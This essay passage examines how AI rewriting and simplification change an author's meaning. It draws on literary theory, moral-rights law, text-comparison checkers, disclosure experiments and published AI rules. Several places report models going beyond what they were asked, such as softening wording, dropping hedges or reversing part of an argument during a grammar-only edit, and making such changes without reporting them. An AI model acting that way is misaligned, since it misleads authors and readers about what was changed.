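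The evidence that overlapping training data explains these shared changes is still indirect, and some findings count against it. Models from the same company presumably share more data with each other than with competitors' models, yet Milička and colleagues found that their styles were often no more alike than those of models from different companies. Overlap may therefore explain the broad direction of the changes better than the details. To test this directly, researchers would have to train two models on collections with no pages in common, tune them in the same way and give them the same texts to rewrite.

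## Whose intention should a rewrite serve?

Knowing why a model replaces "wicked" with "unacceptable" doesn't settle whether the change is wrong. If the author is happy with it, perhaps nobody has grounds for complaint. Critics and scholarly editors have argued for decades about how much an author's wishes count. They were discussing poems and printed books, but their answers also apply to machine rewriting.

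Here is an invented test case. A woman writes in her memoir:

> My father was a coward, I suppose.

A model simplifies the book for people learning English:

> My father was often afraid.

The rewrite changes the memoir's meaning whether the author approves the new sentence or died years before a publisher had the book simplified. It replaces "coward", a judgement, with "afraid", a description of a feeling. It also drops "I suppose", which could be read as reluctant or bitter.

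### Can a poem survive rewording?

The American critic Cleanth Brooks thought it was a mistake to treat the statement people can extract from a poem as its real meaning. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, a chapter of his 1947 book *The Well Wrought Urn*, he compares a poem to a play, which reaches its conclusion through conflict. He argues that a poem holds opposing attitudes in balance and is "an experience rather than any mere statement about experience".

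One could paraphrase Emily Dickinson's "'Hope' is the thing with feathers" as "hope is ever present in the human heart." This fairly reports her opinion but leaves out the poem's image of hope as a bird that sings through storms and never asks for a crumb.

By this standard, a simplification of a poem can be useful but never fully faithful. The poet's approval doesn't change this, because a poet who likes the new version has approved a different poem. The memoir's sentence has a similar tension between a harsh noun and a hesitant ending, and the rewrite removes both.

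Brooks's claim can mean two things, as Currie and Frascaroli (2021), in *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, point out:

- Weak claim: every paraphrase leaves out some part of the poem's meaning.
- Strong claim: some part of the poem's meaning is missing from every possible paraphrase.

They accept the weak claim and doubt the strong one. Their example is a line by T. S. Eliot in which three white leopards sit under a juniper tree. Readers assume that the leopards are in the tree's shade, not buried beneath it, and that their fur is white, not their internal organs. Anyone can state these assumptions outside the poem. But a paraphrase that included them all would be unreadable. It would also mislead, because readers look for a reason when a writer spells out the obvious, as they would if someone mentioned having "exactly two children".

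Currie and Frascaroli object to joining all the partial paraphrases of a poem into a complete one. They argue that nobody has worked out when two paraphrases joined together still make a paraphrase, and that a paraphrase too long to take in would not help anybody understand the poem.

The weak claim helps simplifiers, because a note or a second version can supply what the first leaves out. "I think my father was a coward" keeps most of the meaning of the memoirist's sentence in easy words. Some points belong in any good reading. Elizabeth Barrett Browning's verse novel *Aurora Leigh* ends with Aurora and Romney united, so a simplification that separates them is wrong on almost any theory of poetry.

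### Judging by the words

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, argue that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do; otherwise, a critic has to look outside the poem for evidence of an intention that never took effect in it. They argue that a poem, like a pudding, should be judged only by whether it works.

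They apply the same approach to what a poem means. In a poem about two lovers parting, John Donne writes that "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". One critic took this as a reference to the new astronomy, in which the earth goes round the sun, and Donne certainly knew the work of Kepler and Galileo. Wimsatt and Beardsley think Donne meant an earthquake, because the earth's orbit is smooth, while the speaker is warning against a violent show of grief and has just mentioned floods of tears and tempests of sighs. Donne also says that people reckon what the movement "did and meant", as they would after an event that is over.

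Someone simplifying Donne for teenagers would have to choose between "earthquakes" and "the earth's journey round the sun". On this view, they should base the choice on the poem's language, not on what Donne had been reading.

A living author's approval therefore proves little about whether a rewrite is faithful. Wimsatt and Beardsley imagine a critic writing to Eliot to ask whether the mermaids in "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" come from Donne. They argue that any answer would have nothing to do with the poem. The memoirist can say that she only meant "afraid", but "coward" is a word of blame in English whatever she says. A faithful version would be no harder to produce after her death, since the evidence is in the words.

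Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, reads Wimsatt and Beardsley's essay as claiming that any published text is publicly owned. They do write that the poem "belongs to the public", but their reason is that language is public and anyone can examine it. It doesn't follow that anyone may change the poem. If the words alone carry the meaning, there is more reason to leave them as they are.

The essay also makes an exception for practical messages, and this covers most machine rewriting. Unlike poems, practical messages "are successful if and only if we correctly infer the intention". If the wording of a practical message, such as a complaint to a landlord or a leaflet about a medicine, is unclear, it is sensible to ask the writer.

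### What the author meant

E. D. Hirsch took nearly the opposite view of literature. Leschert (1992), in *A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind*, describes him as championing the belief that "a text means what its author meant". Hirsch separates this meaning from its significance, which is how the meaning relates to something outside the text, such as another period or a different set of values.

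An article in Public Discourse applies the distinction to the US Constitution. In 1985 Justice William Brennan asked what its words mean "in our time", which for Hirsch is a question about significance. A simplifier who follows Hirsch can explain in a note how an old book looks today, but changing the book to suit today's values, as Roald Dahl's publisher did, alters its meaning.

Hirsch thinks different sentences can mean the same thing, which should otherwise encourage simplifiers. But in *The Aims of Interpretation* he also counts tone, mood and value as part of meaning, so a faithful simplification of the memoir would have to keep the daughter's blame as well as the information about her father.

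Her approval could mean several things. She may be confirming what she meant at the time, which is good evidence, especially about "I suppose". She may have forgiven her father since, which would make the new sentence a legitimate revision but not a faithful version of the old one. Or she may just like how it reads, as people often do with a model's prose. If she is dead, a simplifier can still compare the sentence with the rest of the memoir and her letters. Hirsch concedes that nobody can be certain of having recovered an author's meaning, but he thinks it is possible to succeed.

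*The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* objects that Hirsch wanted a science of interpretation and so invented something for it to study, "the author's meaning", which supposedly exists independently of any interpreter. The objection has some force, since the memoirist may never have decided how much she blamed her father. Hirsch's best reply is an anecdote about a theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible but once told Hirsch that he had misinterpreted the theorist's writings.

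Hirsch also admits that nothing in a text forces readers to look for the author's meaning, and he calls looking for it an ethical choice. A publisher who puts the memoirist's name on the simplified edition has arguably made that choice already, because buyers will expect to learn what she thought.

### Which version is the author's?

Scholarly editors often have several versions of a work and must decide which to print. The short guide *Intentionalism* traces one school of editing to Fredson Bowers and names G. Thomas Tanselle as its best representative today. Authors can change their intentions as they write, and editors in this school usually try to recover the final ones.

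An author's latest changes may not reflect their final intention. In a 1976 essay, Tanselle separated changes an author wants from changes an author merely accepts, and revisions that improve a work from those that turn it into a different one. For example, Herman Melville cut the attacks on missionaries from his first book, *Typee*, in 1846 because his American publisher wanted them removed. The scholarly edition that Tanselle helped to edit restored them.

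For Tanselle, then, the question is whether the memoirist preferred "afraid" or only tolerated it. Someone who clicks "accept" on 300 pages has probably tolerated many changes she did not prefer. A simplification made after her death could not be her text, but it could still be a faithful guide to it if it started from a reliable edition and did not replace that edition.

Jerome McGann objected in 1983 that this approach gives the author too much of the credit. According to the guide *Sociology of texts*, he and Donald McKenzie drew attention to everyone who shapes a text, including publishers, printers, booksellers and critics. After Dickinson died in 1886, for example, her first editors regularised her punctuation, changed some of her rhymes and added titles. An editor following Tanselle would remove these changes, and one following McGann would also want to study them, because people read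 her poems in this form for decades.

On McGann's view, the simplified memoir has a history of its own, and its makers include the publisher who wrote the prompt and the company that trained the model. If the author approves the text, she is working with them much as authors have always worked with editors. If she is dead, the new version is evidence about its makers more than about her. This view describes rewrites well but offers little help in deciding whether one is faithful. It seems to require, at most, that an edition identify its makers accurately.

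A chapter on The Victorian Web about editing William Makepeace Thackeray's *Henry Esmond* discusses who has final responsibility for "getting the text right". One common answer is the author who read the proofs and approved the alterations. A memoirist who uses a model to rewrite her work does something similar if she compares its version with her own line by line, but not if she reads only the new version.

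### Other people with a claim

None of these theories addresses in much detail people who can't read the original. Without a simplified version, they may have no book at all. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists plain language among the forms of communication it covers, and requires states to make sure that copyright law is not an unreasonable barrier to cultural works. The 2013 Marrakesh Treaty lets organisations make accessible copies for blind people and others with print disabilities without the copyright owner's permission. These copies must respect the integrity of the original, with allowance for the changes their readers need.

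The treaty's negotiators were thinking mainly of braille, large print and audio, which don't change the wording. It is doubtful whether the treaty permits simplified text, or protects a reader with good eyesight but an intellectual disability. Still, what it allows is a sensible rule for simplification too. Readers with disabilities can fairly ask for any change that helps them understand a book. They can also ask for accuracy, which they need more than most readers because they are the least able to check it.

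Children and language learners have a similar claim, though usually a temporary one. Sutton suggests in *Clearing the brush* that more children might relax about difficult books if more people loosened up about what counts as reading a whole book. He was discussing Laura Hillenbrand's adaptation of her book *Unbroken* for young readers, where she could decide what to leave out.

Virginia Lee Burton died in 1968, so she could not object when her publisher, Houghton, later issued a cut edition of her 1939 picture book *Mike Mulligan and His Steam Shovel*. Redeemed Reader's *A story betrayed* (2023) quotes a bookseller's 2007 complaint about it. The edition barely mentioned that Mike and his steam shovel work faster when people watch, which the plot depends on. The selectman who plots to avoid paying them no longer smiled in "a rather mean way". A publisher may reasonably want a shorter book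 for younger children, and has to sell enough copies to keep any edition in print. But cutting the smile shortens the book by only a few words, and small children learn whom to distrust from details like that.

The person who commissions a rewrite can decide its length, audience and formality. They can also change the argument if they wrote the original, but they shouldn't be able to change what someone else claimed. For instance, a manager may ask for a one-page version of an employee's complaint, but isn't entitled to a milder one.

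People whom a text demeans have a claim even if they never read it, because others will and may treat them accordingly. Six Boxes of Books' *oops i didnt mean to say that* (2009) discusses a chapter of *Mary Poppins* in which the children travel round the world with a compass. P. L. Travers originally had them meet crude racial stereotypes, which she replaced with animals for a 1981 edition. Tanselle would want to know whether she had changed her mind or given in to critics, but a child from one of the groups she caricatured has little reason to care.

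When the author is dead, this claim is a good reason to offer a revised edition, or not to give the old one to young children, but a poor reason to hide the revision. If every copy of an old children's book is rewritten to remove its insults and nobody says so, the people it insulted will also find it harder to show that such insults were once ordinary.

### The right of integrity

The law gives authors some control over changes to their work. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, was added in 1928. It lets authors claim authorship of a work and object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" that would harm their "honor or reputation". Authors keep these rights after selling the copyright, because they are separate from the right to earn money from the work.

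This covers much less than meaning drift. A rewrite that turns "probably" into "certainly" changes the claim, but the author might struggle to show that it damaged their reputation. The memoirist would have the same trouble with "afraid", because if anything the word makes her look kinder.

After the author's death, the right must normally last at least as long as the copyright, though the treaty lets some countries with weaker laws end part of it sooner. Each country also decides who can enforce the right and how, so protection varies widely.

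| Country | When a writer can object | After the writer's death |
|---|---|---|
| France | The change fails to respect the work | Heirs can object for ever |
| Germany | The change threatens the writer's legitimate personal or intellectual interests in the work | Ends after 70 years, with copyright |
| United Kingdom | The change distorts the work or harms the writer's honour or reputation, unless the writer has waived the right | Ends after 70 years, with copyright |
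| United States | No general right for writers, who rely on copyright and contracts | No separate right |

The United States joined the convention in 1989, but the federal law on moral rights that followed covers only some works of visual art. Writers there have sometimes used other laws. In 1975 the comedy group Monty Python went to court after the broadcaster ABC cut 24 minutes from 90 minutes of their programmes, partly to fit in advertisements and partly because it found the material offensive. The next year a federal appeals court relied on copyright and unfair-competition law to stop further broadcasts of the cut version while the case continued.

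Even in France, the right of integrity has limits. When an heir of Victor Hugo tried to block two sequels to *Les Misérables*, France's highest civil court ruled in 2007 that heirs can't forbid a sequel as such once the copyright has expired. They would have to show that it harmed the integrity of Hugo's work. In Britain, by contrast, nobody can use this right to stop a new expurgated edition of Dickens, or one of Shakespeare like Thomas Bowdler's.

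While copyright lasts, the person entitled to object to changes may be the one who ordered them. In Britain, if an author's will doesn't mention the right of integrity, that right generally passes to whoever inherits the copyright. The right applies mainly to publishing and other public uses, so it doesn't stop someone from having a chatbot simplify a novel for their own reading. An author who has agreed to a change can't complain about it later, even if they didn't notice what it did when they approved it.

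### Changes that nobody announces

Brooks, Wimsatt and Beardsley, Hirsch, Tanselle and McGann disagree about what a rewrite should preserve, but each gives a reason to object to changes that readers aren't told about. None of them was writing about language models, so this is an inference from their views. Brooks accepted paraphrase as an aid, but it can only help a reader who knows it isn't the poem. Wimsatt and Beardsley wanted critics to argue from public evidence, and an unmarked substitution tampers with that evidence. A reader who follows Hirsch and doesn't know the text was rewritten will attribute the model's meaning to the author. Tanselle's kind of edition lists the editor's changes so that others can dispute them, and McGann's approach depends on knowing who made which version.

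The agreement has limits, since hardly anyone would want a notice about a corrected comma. But it covers changes the author made. Six Boxes of Books describes several small differences between two copies of Madeleine L'Engle's *The Twenty-Four Days Before Christmas*. Its writer could not tell whether L'Engle or her editors had made them, or which text came first.

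## What keeps a rewrite faithful and its changes visible?

A reader with two copies of L'Engle's story side by side could at least see that somebody had changed it. People who use models can word the request so that less changes, have a program check for missing content, or show readers both texts. The methods that take little effort tend to be weak, and the stronger ones take up a person's time.

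### Asking for smaller changes

A careful prompt takes almost no extra work, but the results so far are mixed. Asking models to keep the author's voice reduced the average change in style by 32 percent. Asking them to keep the writer's political stance made no clear difference, and asking for accuracy made some models overgeneralise more.

A narrow instruction such as "correct the spelling" may keep a rewrite more faithful than "improve this, but keep my meaning", because it calls for less restructuring of sentences. Narrow instructions can still fail, though. Claude Haiku reversed part of a student's argument when told to correct only the grammar.

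A surer method is to give the model less text. If an author pastes in one awkward paragraph, the model can't alter the other twenty pages. Software can similarly replace quotations, figures or legal clauses with placeholders before the text goes to the model, and restore the originals afterwards. In the invented lease, a lawyer could lock "which shall not be unreasonably withheld" and let the model simplify the rest. But a model given only one paragraph lacks context, so it may call a character by the wrong name or spoil a joke that began ten pages earlier.

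An author can also list what a rewrite must keep. For the passage about the dam, the list might include "probably", the fact that the company knew in March, and the word "wicked". Such lists helped models keep more of the moral words in news articles, and a program can check whether each item remains. But an author who already knows that "probably" matters will look for it anyway. A rewrite can also keep a word but put it in the wrong place. "The dam made the flood worse, and the company probably knew about the crack" keeps "probably" but applies it to a different claim.

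### Putting back what went missing

Software can make the list instead. Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI*, had GPT-4 simplify 50 texts about rheumatology from the British Medical Journal. A program then compared each simplification with its source text and made two lists:

- missing terms: medical terms that appear in the source text but not in the simplification
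- missing words: words that appear at least twice in the source text but fewer than two times in the simplification, ignoring very common words and differences in word endings

The researchers then gave GPT-4 both texts and some of the missing items, and told it to work the items in while keeping the language simple. They compared five ways of choosing the items, measuring the results by embedding similarity and by word overlap, which is 2pr ÷ (p + r). Here p is the share of the simplification's words that also appear in the source text, and r is the share of the source's words that also appear in the simplification. They also had another model summarise the texts and compared the summaries in the same way.

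| What GPT-4 put back | Similarity, full texts | Overlap, full texts | Similarity, summaries | Overlap, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.506 | 0.758 | 0.353 |
| All missing terms | 0.916 | 0.656 | 0.761 | 0.391 |
| All missing words | 0.899 | 0.624 | 0.806 | 0.421 |
| The three terms GPT-4 ranked as most important | 0.876 | 0.536 | 0.763 | 0.384 |
| Three random terms | 0.863 | 0.545 | 0.774 | 0.376 |
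| As many random terms as there were missing words | 0.897 | 0.605 | 0.785 | 0.407 |

Putting back all the missing terms worked best for full texts, and putting back all the missing words worked best for summaries. GPT-4's ranking of the terms was not clearly better than chance, since the three it picked beat three random ones on two of the four measures and lost on the other two. This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might choose better. But choosing what matters is the hard part of simplifying, and the loop succeeded mainly by restoring everything that was missing.

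A bigger problem is that both measures score a text higher the more it resembles the source, so a program could get a perfect score by undoing the simplification. Nandiraju and colleagues assume that a more similar text is more complete. They report no reading levels and did not test the texts on readers, so it's unclear whether a patient could still follow a version with all the medical terms restored.

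Both lists would miss many of the small losses that matter most. "Probably" isn't a medical term, and the word list omits it if it occurs only once. The researchers removed common words with a toolkit called NLTK, whose standard English list includes "not", "only" and "because". If they used that list, the program discarded all three words before comparing anything, and "only one study" could become "a study" without being flagged.

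### Checking the claims

Some checkers compare claims instead of words. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A checker can split a rewrite into claims and use a model to test whether the source text entails each one. This should catch "The new dam made the flood worse", because that is only probable in the source. It would pass "The new dam may have made the flood worse", which is weaker than the source but follows from it. To catch that change, the checker must also test whether the rewrite entails each claim in the source. Checkers built for summaries often skip this step, because a summary is supposed to leave things out.

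Another kind of checker writes questions about the source text, answers them from both versions and compares the answers. If it can answer "How long did the trial last?" from the source but not from the rewrite, an editor knows to add the trial's length. But the checker misses any change its questions don't cover.

Each method would probably handle three changes to the passage about the dam as follows. These predictions are based on how the methods work and have not been tested.

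| Change | List of missing technical terms | Entailment in both directions | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably made" becomes "made" | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if a question asks how sure the author is |
| "wicked" becomes "raises serious ethical concerns" | Misses it | Probably catches it | Catches it if a question asks what the author thinks |
| "with admirable restraint" becomes "showed restraint" | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

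All three miss the irony because both versions, read literally, credit the directors with restraint. They would probably also miss a change of voice that keeps every claim.

These checkers need little more than a few extra requests to a model, but a model can misjudge a rewrite, as Qwen did when it missed most of the softening in paraphrases of obscene sentences. It's also hard to tell how good a checker is, because people who label factual errors in simplifications barely agree with one another.

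### Showing every change

A comparison program, like the one in a word processor, looks for the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. It requires no judgement, always marks a missing "not", and is usually free.

Tracked changes mark every edit, whether or not it matters. If "The new dam probably made the flood worse" becomes "The new dam may have contributed to the severity of the flood", the program marks three deleted words and seven inserted ones, and the reader has to notice that the important difference is between "probably" and "may". In a full simplification, nearly every sentence looks like this. Tracked changes therefore work much better for light editing, where each mark is a separate decision, than for simplification.

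Even when changes are marked, somebody has to read the marks. In the experiment with political paragraphs, writers left most of the AI versions unchanged, and an author who does the same will approve most of the model's changes. A chatbot can summarize its changes in a short list that is easier to read, but the list is also generated text and may leave out a change the author would have objected to.

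Printing the original beside the rewrite lets readers see every change, and they can check just the passages they care about. This works well for a pupil who uses a modern paraphrase to read a scene of Shakespeare. People who can't read the original gain less, although a relative, teacher or lawyer can check the rewrite for them. Printing both versions also doubles the length, which may put off the readers a simplification is meant to help.

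### What disclosure does to readers

Adding a label such as "rewritten by AI" takes much less work than any of this. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested how readers respond to one. They took an article about local emergency managers who no longer count on FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, and had ChatGPT and Grok rewrite it in four ways, using either neutral or highly emotional language and giving either several points of view or only one. Two other models and three reviewers with expertise in political science checked the rewrites.

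The researchers recruited 180 Americans, 45 for each version. Participants read the rewrite without knowing about the model and rated it from 1 to 7. The researchers then told them what had happened, showed them the original article and asked for new ratings. Another 45 people read only the original.

| Version | Bias, before disclosure | Trust, before disclosure | Trust, after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
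| Original article | 5.00 | 5.38 | – |
| Neutral, several views | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.49 |
| Emotional, several views | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.09 |
| Neutral, one view | 5.02 | 5.20 | 4.87 |
| Emotional, one view | 5.16 | 5.42 | 4.87 |

Before the disclosure, readers hardly noticed the slant. They rated the neutral one-sided version almost exactly as biased as the original, although the model had cut the opposing views from it. The emotional versions affected how people felt, with disgust rising from 2.62 to 3.36 on a five-point scale, but trust stayed about the same.

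After the disclosure, trust fell by about a quarter of a point on average, although the paper's abstract says that disclosure modestly improved trust. The drop was barely significant in one statistical test, and another showed no reliable effect. Participants saw the original with the disclosure, so their trust may have fallen because they compared the two texts rather than because of the disclosure itself.

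More worryingly, readers did not reliably tell a slanted rewrite from a fairer one, even with the original in front of them. When asked what the model had changed, people who had read the neutral version with several views reported slightly more distortion than the other groups, though the difference could be chance.

The participants may not have tried very hard. The researchers discarded written comments from 115 of the 225 participants because they were off-topic, copied, apparently written by AI or otherwise unusable, but kept the same people's ratings. Careless ratings would make the versions look alike. The study also used only one article, and earlier experiments that Khatiwada and colleagues review had mixed results on whether disclosure lowers readers' opinion of a text.

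A simpler objection to a bare label is that it looks the same on a faithful rewrite as on a distorted one, so it can only make readers who believe it more suspicious of both. Still, many people want one. When the researchers asked about AI summaries that make distressing news less upsetting without altering the facts, 34 percent of participants were comfortable with them only if they were clearly labeled, and 29 percent accepted them without conditions.

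### What developers ask of their models

Companies also write rules for how their models should treat a request, such as OpenAI's public Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current text on 29 October 2026, which has faithfulness to human intent as one of five underlying values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

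In one of the spec's examples, a person might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By the same reasoning, a model that corrects an angry letter could ask whether the writer wants it calmer, but shouldn't calm it without asking.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another part of the new version that could work against this, a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, models should use such information silently or naturally when possible, without overriding the details of a request. This probably improves conversation, but a model editing someone's complaint might soften it without telling them because it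 has a record that they dislike harsh language.

In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) told models to say so when they could not follow an instruction, and then to carry out the rest. If a country's law forced a model to leave something out, each response had to state what kind of information was missing and why, and to identify anything added. These disclosures were close to an editor's note, but they covered only changes that the law required.

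The 2025 text also let models transform some restricted material that users supplied. It banned sexual content involving minors even when users supplied it, but allowed non-graphic references to rape or abuse in personal accounts. A model that followed this rule could have translated the sentence about a 15-year-old's assault that Gemini left untranslated. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, considers them similar in practice.

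Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must be open about declining. It should not hand over a watered-down result and pretend otherwise, which the constitution treats as a form of dishonesty.

These are good rules for a model that refuses to translate a slur. They help less with ordinary meaning drift, because a model that drops "probably" hasn't declined anything and may have no record of a change to report. Written rules also describe only an aim. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

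### Wikipedia and the European Union

In March 2026, the English-language Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline that bars editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and basic copy-editing. Editors may ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing and use some of them after checking each one, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline includes a warning that models can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

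Wikipedia already made changes unusually easy to see, because it keeps earlier versions of every article and lets anyone compare two of them. But if an editor has a chatbot polish a paragraph before posting it, the history shows only the polished version. The rule therefore depends largely on editors being honest and on other volunteers recognising a model's style. It also leaves volunteers who are less confident writing in English with less help than a chatbot could give.

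Moral rights law protects authors from some distortions, while the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, are meant for the public. Companies that provide text-generating systems must mark the output so that software can detect it. This duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning.

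Spelling correction is clearly exempt and an essay that a model writes from a one-line prompt is not, but simplification is less clear. A simplification that keeps the meaning may be exempt, while one that presents a suspicion as fact may not be. A company would have to compare the original with the rewrite to know which it had produced, and nobody makes that comparison for most rewrites.

Under a separate duty, anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor checks a model's simplified report therefore doesn't have to tell readers about the model under this rule. That is reasonable if the editor compares the report with its source, but less so if the editor reads only the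 new version. Even when the duty applies, the publisher doesn't have to say what changed.

### The scholar's list

Scholarly editors solved much of this problem for print. A scholarly edition normally begins by stating which version it follows and what kinds of change the editor has made. It then lists the places where its text differs from other versions. If the simplified memoir had such a list, one entry might read:

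> was often afraid] was a coward, I suppose *manuscript*

The edition's wording comes before the bracket and the manuscript's comes after it, so a reader who prefers "coward" can restore it. Readers of *The Family Shakespeare* needed a second book to restore the original wording.

Editors can also shorten the list of changes by itemizing only those that affect meaning. In 1950 the English scholar W. W. Greg called these "substantives" and distinguished them from "accidentals" such as spelling and punctuation. An edition can list every substantive change and describe the accidental ones in a general statement. A program that compares a model's edit with the draft could similarly put changes to hedges, negatives, numbers and words of blame at the top. An author is more likely to read ten marked changes than three hundred, though the program would sometimes rank a change wrongly, since even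 a comma can change who did what.

An editor needs months or years to compile a list like this for a long book, and even an automatic list would be useless for a levelled novel because it would be longer than the novel. The statement of principles would still fit on a page. Penguin Readers already publishes its limit on clauses, and a publisher that uses a model could add which version it started from, what instructions it gave the model and whether anyone compared the two texts. To be honest with readers, the publisher might also have to say that the model removed most of the hedges.
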